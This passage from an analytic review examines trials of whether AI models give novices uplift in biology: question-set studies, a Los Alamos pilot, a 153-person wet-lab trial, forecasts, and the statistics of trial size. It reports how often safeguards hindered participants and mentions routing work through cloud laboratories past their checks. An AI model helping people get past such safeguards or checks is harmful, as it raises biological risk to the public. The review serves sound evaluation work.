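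The exception was the 13-hour task, where the arms did not differ significantly. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given everyone the key research paper, so nobody had to find it. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Scale AI's own summary says the gaps were largest on "longer, more complex tasks", which is odd because the longest task showed no significant gain.

### Comparisons with experts and with models alone

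Experts without AI had answered questions from four of the sets, and novices with models scored higher than the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2%, but on molecular biology they scored 25.3% to the experts' 32.5%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half. Experts and novices may also have answered different questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that experts' accuracy on the pathogen test was measured on subsets of questions matched to each expert.

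The best models working alone usually outscored the novices using them. On molecular biology, the models scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%; on LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but novices often lack the knowledge to judge them. One participant got contradictory answers from two models on a virology question and had to look elsewhere. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

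On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. That gap is about one right answer out of 18 questions, but Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that people add something on open-ended problems. The researchers stopped collecting data on this set early because some participants had found the questions posted online.

### How often safeguards got in the way

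In the study, 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, according to a language model that labeled their written notes. The researchers had asked participants to note unhelpful or frustrating answers, but had not asked specifically about refusals, and they counted anyone who mentioned no difficulty as having had none.

The labeling looks questionable. The published percentages fit 77 records from the model arm and 68 from the control arm, but the study had only 57 participants, so it probably counted some people several times. The same process labeled about 25% of the model arm's records and 22% of the control arm's as containing an "LLM refusal". People in the control arm had no model to refuse them, so either the label means something else or the labeling was unreliable.

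Many of the questions also gave a model little reason to refuse. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the Virology Capabilities Test excludes explicitly hazardous material. When the researchers gave the 13-hour virology task to four models working alone, two refused most or all of the prompts. The evidence from Zhang and colleagues supports the claim that safeguards rarely stopped novices from getting help with dual-use questions, but not their broader conclusion that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use.

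### How random was the assignment?

Only the 47 people who did the programming and long virology tasks were randomly assigned to an arm. The other ten alternated, doing one task with models and the next without. Medical researchers don't accept alternation as randomization, because anyone can foresee the next assignment. These ten also picked their tasks from a shared spreadsheet. A rule steered them to the set with the fewest completed tasks, but they still had a little room to save a promising question for a turn with the models. Nothing suggests that anyone did this, and it could hardly explain such a large gap. Alternation also has the advantage of comparing each person with themselves.

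Still, most of the evidence for uplift comes from the six question sets, which were in the non-randomized part of the study. The randomized part had four tasks, with about 15 people on each. The model arm did significantly better on two of them. Nobody in either arm scored on the third, and the fourth was the 13-hour task. The randomized evidence for uplift is real but much more mixed than the headline figure suggests.

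The answers to the question sets aren't independent observations either, because several hundred of them came from the same ten people. Suppose ten people each answer 20 questions with a model and 20 without, and get 17% and 5% right. Treating all 400 answers as independent gives:

standard error = √(0.17 × 0.83/200 + 0.05 × 0.95/200) = 3.1 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gain would then run from about 6 to 18 points. But some people get more out of a model than others. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 8 points, a sample of ten people adds 8/√10 = 2.5 points of uncertainty, and asking them more questions can't reduce it:

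combined standard error = √(3.1² + 2.5²) = 4.0 percentage points

With so few people, the interval widens to about 3 to 21 points, so the gain remains but its size is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues describe a statistical model that allows for repeated answers in their analysis of participants' writing, but they don't describe the model they used for the accuracy interval, so readers can't tell whether 2.63 to 6.87 is wide enough. SecureBio, which helped run the study, later counted only the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues as sufficiently large.

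### Why this trial found a gain and those of 2024 did not

Extra time is the weakest explanation. RAND's participants could each spend 80 hours on a plan, far more than anyone had in the new study. Most of the new study's questions allowed an hour and a half, not much more than the hour per task under OpenAI's five-hour limit. Time did help people use the models, since scores rose during most tasks in the model arm but barely moved in the control arm.

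Objective scoring probably made the gain easier to detect, because fixed answers remove the noise of graders' opinions. On three of the sets, participants had to identify every correct statement in a list. A list of five statements has 32 possible combinations, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time. The control arm's score of 5.1% on the virology test suggests that most of its members were close to guessing. From such a low baseline, even a moderate gain in percentage points is large as a ratio.

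Newer models are probably the main reason. Ho and Berg show that models mostly scored below experts on public biology benchmarks in early 2023 and clearly above them two years later. If GPT-4 couldn't answer the questions correctly, it could hardly have given novices the same help.

The form of the tasks may matter nearly as much. In the Oxford medical trial, people often failed to give the chatbot the information it needed. Here a participant could paste in the whole question, and in about 80% of the model arm's records someone asked a model directly for the answer. A person planning an attack would have to work out what to ask and would not have a list of possible answers.

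The study can't separate these explanations because it changed the models, the tasks and the scoring at once. Giving some novices GPT-4 and others o3 on the same questions would isolate the effect of newer models. Adding a plan-writing task for both groups would show how much the results depend on the form of the task.

### What a large gain implies about danger

Ho and Berg argue that poor scores on biology benchmarks are a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good scores are ambiguous. The same is roughly true of computer-based uplift trials, as long as the tasks cover the routes that matter. After the 2026 result, nobody can assume that novices are unable to get expert-level answers out of a chatbot, but the result doesn't show that they could use those answers to make anything.

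Suppose a novice must first get the information right and then complete the rest of the work, and the second step has a 1% chance of success. Raising the chance of getting the information right from 5% to 17% raises the overall chance of success from 0.05% to 0.17%. The danger per attempt more than triples but remains small, and whether it is tolerable depends on how many people try. The gain adds no danger if novices cannot do the rest of the work, and very little if the few who can would have found the information anyway.

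In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people with models of the same generation were not significantly more likely to complete the workflow. Even at a computer, the novices studied by Zhang and colleagues were often wrong without knowing it. Answers given with 100% confidence were right only about 45% of the time for people with models and about 35% for people without them. If the errors were independent and nobody caught them, a project that depended on five such answers from people with models would get all five right about 2% of the time (0.45⁵). A real attacker could notice a failure and try again, but a trial at a computer hardly measures this.

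## Tasks done in a laboratory

Mistakes in a laboratory usually show up eventually, because the cells die or nothing grows on the plate. Participants can then consult the model or the search engine again and retry. They also have to find the right equipment and learn to use it. The first laboratory trials were very small. Gupta and colleagues list one that Anthropic reported in 2025, with eight participants, no statistical test and no evidence of uplift.

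### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. None had worked in a biology laboratory. Five, chosen at random, could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The other five had only the internet. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could make a second attempt. The researchers then checked for proinsulin with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules.

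| | Internet only | ChatGPT o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In the last row, which is the most reliable, the arms differ by one person. If the same five people would have succeeded with or without the model, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the model arm half the time. Even the larger gap on the first attempt would arise by chance about 26% of the time. The results are consistent with uplift, as the researchers said, but they are just as consistent with no uplift.

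An expert also gave hints to participants who got stuck. This was sensible in a pilot because it let the researchers watch people at every stage of the work. But more people failed in the control arm, so that arm may have received more help, which would have narrowed the gap between the arms. The researchers also thought their task was too easy to reveal uplift, since most of the control arm eventually finished. They recommended tasks that almost nobody can complete without a model, if necessary by limiting time or mislabeling samples. Following that advice could make a task so hard that nearly everyone fails, as happened in RAND's trial.

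The researchers' observations were more informative than the counts. In early sessions, participants used a version of ChatGPT that could watch through a camera and talk. They found it distracting and mostly went back to text. It also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, points out that a confident error at the bench can waste hours of work.

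Romero-Severson and colleagues suggested that models could refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment, though this would also hinder students. They concluded that future studies should focus on how uplift happens rather than on statistical significance, but the next trial attempted both.

### 153 novices for eight weeks

The trial by Hong and colleagues had fifteen times as many participants. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran it, describes it in a summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, as the largest and longest in-person randomized trial of AI in biology. It took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques.

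Of the 153 participants, 76 had only the internet and 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block hazardous requests. Everyone had 39 sessions of four hours each to attempt five tasks:

- micropipetting, which means measuring out tiny volumes of liquid accurately;
- cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and multiplying;
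- molecular cloning, which here meant joining pieces of DNA into two specified rings;
- virus production, in which cells make a harmless virus;
- RNA quantification, which means measuring how much of a genetic molecule a sample contains.

Together, the tasks model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. For safety, the trial used a virus that cannot replicate by itself, and the tasks used unrelated materials, so participants could not combine the products into anything dangerous.

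The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the machines. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

The preregistration and blinding described earlier applied throughout. A separate committee of three, who also did not know which arm participants were in, decided who had attended enough sessions to count in a secondary analysis. The main analysis kept everyone in their assigned arm and counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not completing the tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three developers belong, partly funded the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

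### What the novices achieved

| Endpoint | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
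| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

Five people in the control arm and four in the model arm completed the core. Active Site explains that with so few completions, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The interval is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, so the trial had little power to answer its main question. But the researchers had named that question in advance, which prevented the kind of dispute that followed OpenAI's trial, where people argued about which comparison was the main one.

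Cell culture provides the best evidence that models helped. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). In the full model arm, people also succeeded about six days sooner on average (95% confidence interval 1 to 11 days).

The significant result warrants some caution because the test was one-sided and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four individual tasks, which they thought each measured a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have required p below 0.0125. Attendance was also recorded after random assignment, so if models affected who kept attending, the people left in each arm may have differed.

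The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, the share of participants who completed the step was larger in the model arm than in the control arm. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people are counted at every step and someone who never starts a task misses all its later steps. Separate analyses of each task put the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%. Some of the early steps recorded only that a participant had begun or had requested materials.

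### Pooling the five tasks

Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all five tasks. Each task alone gives a noisy estimate of how much models help, but if the true effects are similar, each task also provides some information about the others. The statistical model therefore moves every estimate toward the average, and moves the noisiest ones furthest. It also estimates each participant's general skill, so that several successes by one talented person don't count as independent pieces of evidence.

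For a typical task of this kind, the researchers estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, if the statistical model is right.) They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. Access multiplied the rate of completing all three core tasks by an estimated 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

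The second estimate is surprising, since people with models completed the core slightly less often. The pooled estimate favors the model arm because it also uses results from the tasks where that arm did better. Pooling is reasonable if models help about equally with every task, but doubtful if they help with some tasks and mislead people on others.

The pooled estimate also depends on the method of pooling. A cruder method, averaging the five ratios in the table weighted by their precision, gives only about 1.1. Micropipetting gets most of the weight in that average, and its ratio could not have exceeded 1.3 because 78% of the control arm succeeded at it. The estimate of 1.42 is a prediction for a new task, where there may be more room to improve.

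The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, when low completion rates had weakened the planned tests. The hope of a better result can influence such a choice, as it can when an endpoint is picked after the fact. Hong and colleagues reduced that worry by labeling the analysis as post hoc, publishing their code and comparing four versions of the statistical model, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates. Still, the estimate of 1.42 is best treated as a hypothesis for the next trial, which could name a pooled measure as its primary endpoint.

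### Where the models went wrong

The participants' conversations suggest that models helped more with some tasks than others. For cell culture, people obtained usable step-by-step instructions. Cloning required analyzing DNA sequences and recommending materials, and the models often got both wrong. People with models first requested materials sooner than people in the control arm, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate.

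The completion figures fit this explanation. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and cloning had completed the core. Fourteen people with models produced the virus, but only four of them also succeeded at cloning. In the control arm, five of the nine who produced the virus also succeeded at cloning. If the model arm had matched that share, about eight people in it would have completed the core, and the primary result would have favored the models. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce such a difference between the arms about one time in five.

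In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues of SecureBio and RAND published a more detailed analysis of the model arm's cloning attempts. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and the right method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces, and their notebooks showed that they used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

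The recount changes the estimate of how hard the manual work was. Twelve of the 56 people succeeded, which is 21%, but the rate is 41% among the 29 who had a workable plan. The higher figure may overstate an average novice's manual skill, since people who planned carefully may also have worked carefully. The recount also means that the original analysis overstated the model arm's progress on at least one intermediate step.

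Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions than the 2025 models did. Repeating the trial could therefore show more uplift even if novices are no better with their hands.

Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This comparison slightly favors YouTube, because participants divided their questions among several models, but a video can also show what healthy cells look like in a way that text can't. Although a few participants in the model arm hardly used the models, the arm averaged 23 messages a day per person, so lack of use doesn't explain the result. Participants in that arm also lost some faith in the models during the trial.

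Participants' own abilities mattered about as much as access to a model. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, and access to a model was associated with about 1.8 times the odds.

### The gap between written tests and the bench

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. When Zhang and colleagues gave novices models of that generation, the novices' odds of answering a biology question correctly rose about fourfold. In the laboratory trial, the largest increase in the odds of success on any task was 1.8-fold, for cell culture.

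*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two trials, concludes that the mental barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The recount of the cloning attempts complicates this conclusion. Many participants failed at a mental step, choosing the DNA, while over two thirds of the participants with models managed cell culture, which depends heavily on manual technique.

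Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how useful models are to beginners because experts write the questions. The participants may also have needed more than four hours of training to get the best out of the models.

Another likely reason is that people in the control arm had time to learn from the internet and their own mistakes, which left less for a model to add. In the laboratory they had up to 156 hours, unlimited attempts and test results to learn from, whereas people without models in the trial by Zhang and colleagues usually had an hour and a half per question. More than half of the laboratory control arm mastered cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor.

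The trials differed in several ways, so nobody can say how much each explanation contributes. Researchers could measure the gap more directly by giving the same novices a written test on a procedure and then having them carry it out, with access to a model randomly assigned for both parts.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants in each arm would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

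| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists overestimated novices' success rates the most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they may have been closest to the truth about the size of the uplift. Their median forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between them are uncertain.

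The forecasts show that the result was a surprise. Without them, people could have claimed afterwards that they had always expected novices to fail. They also show how much the result changed the forecasters' views of the danger. The forecasters had estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

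Parry and colleagues also found that the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial showed 25% of people with models completing the core, compared with only 5% of those without. The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the model arm was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Those forecasts look low now that newer models avoid some of the errors that held participants back.

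### The cost in money and time

The trial cost $1.9 million. Luca Righetti, a co-author who works at METR, later put the cost of LAB-Bench, one of the benchmarks Zhang and colleagues used, at $2.9 million, and that of the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million. He thinks the shortage of people who can organize such trials is a greater obstacle than cost, since this one required four people's full attention for over a year.

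The cost comparison somewhat understates the relative cost of trials, because developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model. Righetti replies that models now beat most benchmarks within months, after which a benchmark can no longer rule out danger. He also says that adding another model to a trial is cheap once participants are in place. That is true if participants all share the same selection of models, but measuring each model's uplift separately would require another arm with dozens more participants.

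The delay is a more serious problem. AI companies released four new leading models while the trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. A company usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the benchmarks are still a good guide, and testing individual models with the benchmarks in between.

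Righetti accepts that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it would not work for open-weight models, which people can download and keep. Even for other models, the public would bear the extra risk until the results of the next trial came out. He therefore advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

### Laboratory work since then

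Active Site said it would repeat the study, but no trial of similar size appears to have followed by early December 2026. Reflection, which develops the Beam model, was in the early stages of laboratory trials in November, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

The UK AI Security Institute had reached a more worrying conclusion in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies found that novices with a language model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. This doesn't contradict the trial by Hong and colleagues, because success with a model shows uplift only if people without one succeed less often. In that trial, 55% of people without a model succeeded at cell culture.

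Developers are also testing what models can do without a human. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out as much as it could of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. Such a test is quicker than a trial with people, but the only things that can go wrong in a simulation are those its designers thought to include.

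### How close this comes to the critics' standard

Of the uplift trials so far, the one by Hong and colleagues comes closest to what critics such as Marcus asked for. An outside organization ran it, although the industry helped pay. Its preregistration and careful blinding also distinguish it from the other trials. The trial would have detected an effect large enough to let most novices complete the work. Its main weakness was that too few participants finished for the primary endpoint to show whether the models helped or hindered them.

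The conditions were still very different from those of a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the necessary materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The researchers had simplified some tasks, particularly cloning, and the virus was easier to make than influenza. These conditions probably made success more likely than it would be for someone starting alone. But participants worked only four hours a day, could not study at home or ask anyone for advice, and had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined attacker could continue for months.

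It is harder to tell how these conditions affected the *difference* between the arms. A model might be most useful for finding suppliers or setting up a laboratory, neither of which the trial covered. But it might add little for someone with enough time to learn everything from videos.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a reply to the trial, repeats the argument for studying experts instead of novices. A laboratory trial with experts would be valuable, but enough experts would be hard to find, and the tasks would have to be closer to dangerous research to challenge them.

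A novice may not need to do the laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes someone who designs an experiment with a model and has trained staff carry it out, or sends it to a cloud laboratory, a company that runs customers' experiments with automated equipment. That person would need no manual skill, and the main obstacles would be getting the design right and getting the order past the company's checks. Researchers could test this with a harmless product by giving some novices a model and others only the internet, then counting how many of each group's designs work.

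## How many participants a trial needs

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues enrolled 153 people and still could not answer its main question. Whether a trial is big enough depends on how large an uplift it should detect, how much results vary between people, and how often the researchers are prepared to be wrong. One formula connects these:

minimum detectable effect = (threshold multiplier + power multiplier) × standard error

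In a two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction, a result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of that size would reach significance only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the cutoff as above it. To reach significance in 80% of trials, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.80. The standard error in the invented trial of 64 people was 0.5 points, so the true effect would have to be 1.4 points, as stated earlier.

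The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many people.

### RAND's twelve teams

Mouton and colleagues reported a difference of −0.22 points and a t-value of −0.49. The t-value is the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error was 0.22/0.49, or about 0.45. Recalculating it from the twelve published scores gives 0.457.

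Twelve scores give only a rough idea of how much plans vary, so the multipliers have to be a little larger than usual, about 2.24 for the threshold and 3.1 in total:

smallest significant difference = 2.24 × 0.457 = 1.0 points

minimum detectable effect = 3.1 × 0.457 = 1.4 points

The RAND report says that the sample could have detected a change of "approximately 1.0". That is the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant. If the true uplift had been one point, about half of such trials would have found no significant difference. The true uplift would have had to be 1.4 points for the trial to have the customary 80% power. That is nearly half the distance from an "untenable" plan to a "problematic" one.

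Mouton and colleagues also wrote that a sample ten times larger could detect a difference of 0.22. With 120 teams, the standard error would fall to 0.457/√10 = 0.144. A difference of 0.22 would then be about 1.5 standard errors, which is still not significant, and the test would have about one-third power to detect a true effect of that size. An observed difference of 0.22 would be significant only with about 16 times the original number of teams. Reaching 80% power would take about 33 times the original number, or roughly 400 teams. Those 1,200 people could spend up to 96,000 hours in total on their plans. A tenfold increase is nearly enough for a one-sided test with 50% power, but RAND's p-values were two-sided.

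That trial would not be worth running anyway, because a sample size should be based on the smallest uplift that would matter. The figure of 0.22 is only the observed estimate, and it favored the teams without a model.

### Why a team counts once

RAND's main comparison produced only twelve independent results from 36 people, because each team of three wrote one plan and received one score. A talented member raises the whole team's score, and the members' good and bad luck can't average out as it would if they worked separately. Treating the 36 people as independent would wrongly shrink the standard error to 0.26 and make the minimum detectable effect appear to be less than 0.8 points.

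If teammates hand in separate work, they count for something between one person and three. The usual correction is:

effective sample = people/(1 + (team size − 1) × correlation between teammates)

If teammates' scores have a correlation of 0.3, 36 people in teams of three provide about as much statistical information as 22 independent participants (36/1.6). If teammates share a single score, the correlation is 1 and the effective number of participants falls to 12, the number of teams.

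*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), a study of groups of three deciding how to divide money between charities, correctly bases its power calculation on groups. For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 258 people, or 86 groups, the number the formula requires to detect a difference of 0.35 standard deviations after correction for three comparisons. Only 68 groups finished, which raises the detectable difference to about 0.39 standard deviations. Dropout is especially damaging in team studies because losing one member can mean losing the whole group's result.

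Some attackers would work in groups, so testing teams can be realistic. It also triples the number of people needed for each result.

### OpenAI's 25 people per arm

OpenAI had 25 people in each arm of each cohort. Without the spread of the scores, the calculation has to be in standard deviations:

standard error = √(1/25 + 1/25) = 0.283 standard deviations

one-sided test at 0.05: (1.64 + 0.84) × 0.283 = 0.70

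two-sided test at 0.05: (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.283 = 0.79

one-sided test corrected for 50 tests: (3.09 + 0.84) × 0.283 = 1.11

The last line assumes 50 tests, as before. An uplift of 1.11 standard deviations would put the average person with GPT-4 ahead of about 87% of the people without it, so OpenAI was right to say it could detect only very large effects.

Correcting for 50 tests multiplies the required sample size by about 2.5. Naming a single primary endpoint in advance would therefore have increased the trial's power as much as recruiting 150 more people, at no cost.

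### The laboratory trial's rare endpoint

Hong and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance. They expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the model arm to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per arm would have given them 90% power to detect that difference with a one-sided test. The plan went wrong, as the control arm's results show.

| Success in the control arm | Expected | Observed |
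|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% |

Planning on the outside forecasters' medians of 12% and 27% would have led to a larger trial, with about 115 people per arm.

Suppose that models truly double the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. For a one-sided test with 80% power, the number of people needed in each arm is:

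(1.64 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868)/(0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 250

A two-sided test needs about 320 people per arm to have 80% power to detect a doubling of the completion rate. The trial had 76 or 77 per arm, which gave it about 39% power, so it would usually have missed a doubling. Hong and colleagues similarly estimated 36% power if models doubled the odds of success and 73% if they tripled them. The trial would have reached 80% power only if the true completion rate with models was about 20%, three times the control arm's.

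The rarer the success, the more people a trial needs to detect a doubling.

| Success without and with a model | People per arm | Expected successes in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 62 | 37 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 250 | 50 |
| 1% and 2% | 1,825 | 55 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 18,500 | 56 |

The last column varies much less than the others. A trial with a rare endpoint needs about 50 successes, however many participants that takes, and this trial had nine.

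The exception is a task that nobody in the control arm could complete. Five successes in the model arm would then be significant in a one-sided test, because chance would put all five there only about 3% of the time. With 77 people in the model arm, a true success rate of about 9% would give 80% power. This supports Romero-Severson and colleagues' recommendation to choose tasks that almost nobody can complete without a model, provided that some people with a model do complete them.

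### Measuring partial progress

Recording only whether each participant finished discards most of the information, because someone who failed at the last step counts the same as someone who never started. Scoring how far each participant got uses everyone's results.

Measuring how far participants progress, instead of only whether they finish, can greatly reduce the number a trial needs. Suppose progress follows a bell curve, only people beyond a certain point finish, and access to a model moves everyone forward by the same amount. Raising completion from 6.6% to 13.2% then corresponds to a shift of 0.39 standard deviations in progress. Detecting that shift directly takes about 82 people per arm, close to the number Hong and colleagues had, instead of 250. Real progress through a protocol is less smooth than a bell curve, so the saving would probably be smaller.

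Hong and colleagues had preregistered a milestone for each task, but most of these came too late in the task to distinguish participants who had made a good start from those who had made none. Their later analysis of 22 smaller steps was more sensitive. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest splitting a protocol into segments and letting participants attempt each one even if they failed the one before, so that everyone contributes a result for every segment.

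But a model that gets people through the easy steps and then misleads them at the hard one would score well on progress while adding little danger. In the laboratory trial, the model arm was ahead at every step except the last one in cloning, which is the step that matters. A graded measure makes a good primary endpoint if researchers give more weight to the steps that stop most people and set the weights before the trial.

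Researchers can also reduce the variation between participants, for instance by giving them more specific guidance, as Mouton and colleagues wanted for RAND's teams. Halving the spread of scores increases precision as much as quadrupling the sample. Measuring participants' ability beforehand and adjusting for it also helps. If the baseline test has a correlation of 0.5 with the final score, the adjustment reduces the number of participants needed by a quarter.

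Gupta and colleagues got more data from each person by having one group plan without a model on the first day and revise its plans with a model on the second. The first-day plans also counted towards the control group. But no group revised its plans without a model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time.

### False alarms and missed effects

A trial needs more participants if it uses a stricter significance threshold to reduce false alarms or higher power to reduce missed effects. The table gives the number of people per arm needed to detect an uplift of 0.4 standard deviations with a two-sided test.

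| Threshold | 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99 | 163 |
| 0.005 | 167 | 248 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects and planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when earlier studies offer no guide. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power for safety trials. The stricter threshold and the higher power each increase the sample by about two thirds, so a team that can afford only one has to decide whether a false positive or a missed effect is worse.

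The argument for a p-value threshold of 0.005 is that the field is young, early results set precedents, and researchers can analyze their data in many ways, which gives them many chances to find an effect by luck. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They also ask researchers to report exact p-values and describe the evidence as "suggestive" or "strong", so that less depends on which side of the threshold a result falls.

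OpenAI's view that false negatives may be far worse supports the opposite conclusion. The company wanted its trial to work as a tripwire, a test that gives warning when a model becomes dangerous, and the trial would be of little use for this if it often missed dangerous models.

We can test both arguments on the invented trial. Suppose an uplift of one point would be dangerous and the company raises an alarm whenever a one-sided test is significant.

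| Threshold | Harmless models that set off an alarm | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 36% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 12% |

If one model in ten is dangerous, the threshold of 0.05 minimizes expected harm when missing a dangerous model is about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold of 0.005 is best only if a false alarm is about 2.6 times as bad as a miss, which is hard to believe for biological weapons. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is about 0.27.

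OpenAI's argument can be taken too far, however. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule sets off an alarm for 84% of harmless models, and the company may as well skip the trial and build the safeguards. A trial is useful only when false alarms also do real harm, for example by triggering safeguards that stop legitimate scientists from getting help, or by happening so often that people ignore them.

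OpenAI did not follow its own argument in its analysis. For a true uplift of 0.8 standard deviations, correcting for 50 tests raised the chance of missing the effect from about 13% to about two thirds.

The strict threshold makes sense for a general scientific claim, such as that language models make novices better at laboratory work, because other researchers will build on it. A company deciding whether to add safeguards to a particular model should accept weaker evidence, because it can relax the safeguards later but can't undo the damage from an attack. The same trial can serve both purposes if the researchers report the estimate and exact p-value, and the company announces its looser rule beforehand.

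Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. In RAND's trial, only a difference of about one point or more could have been significant. If the true uplift had been half a point, any significant positive result would have overstated it by a factor of two or more. People worried about exaggerated claims therefore have as much reason to want large trials as people worried about missed dangers.

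### The case against seeking power

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from their pilot that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argued that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather collect a detailed record of how people use the model, including the number and type of mistakes at each stage. They added that regulators and designers don't currently need such studies for a "go/no-go" decision.

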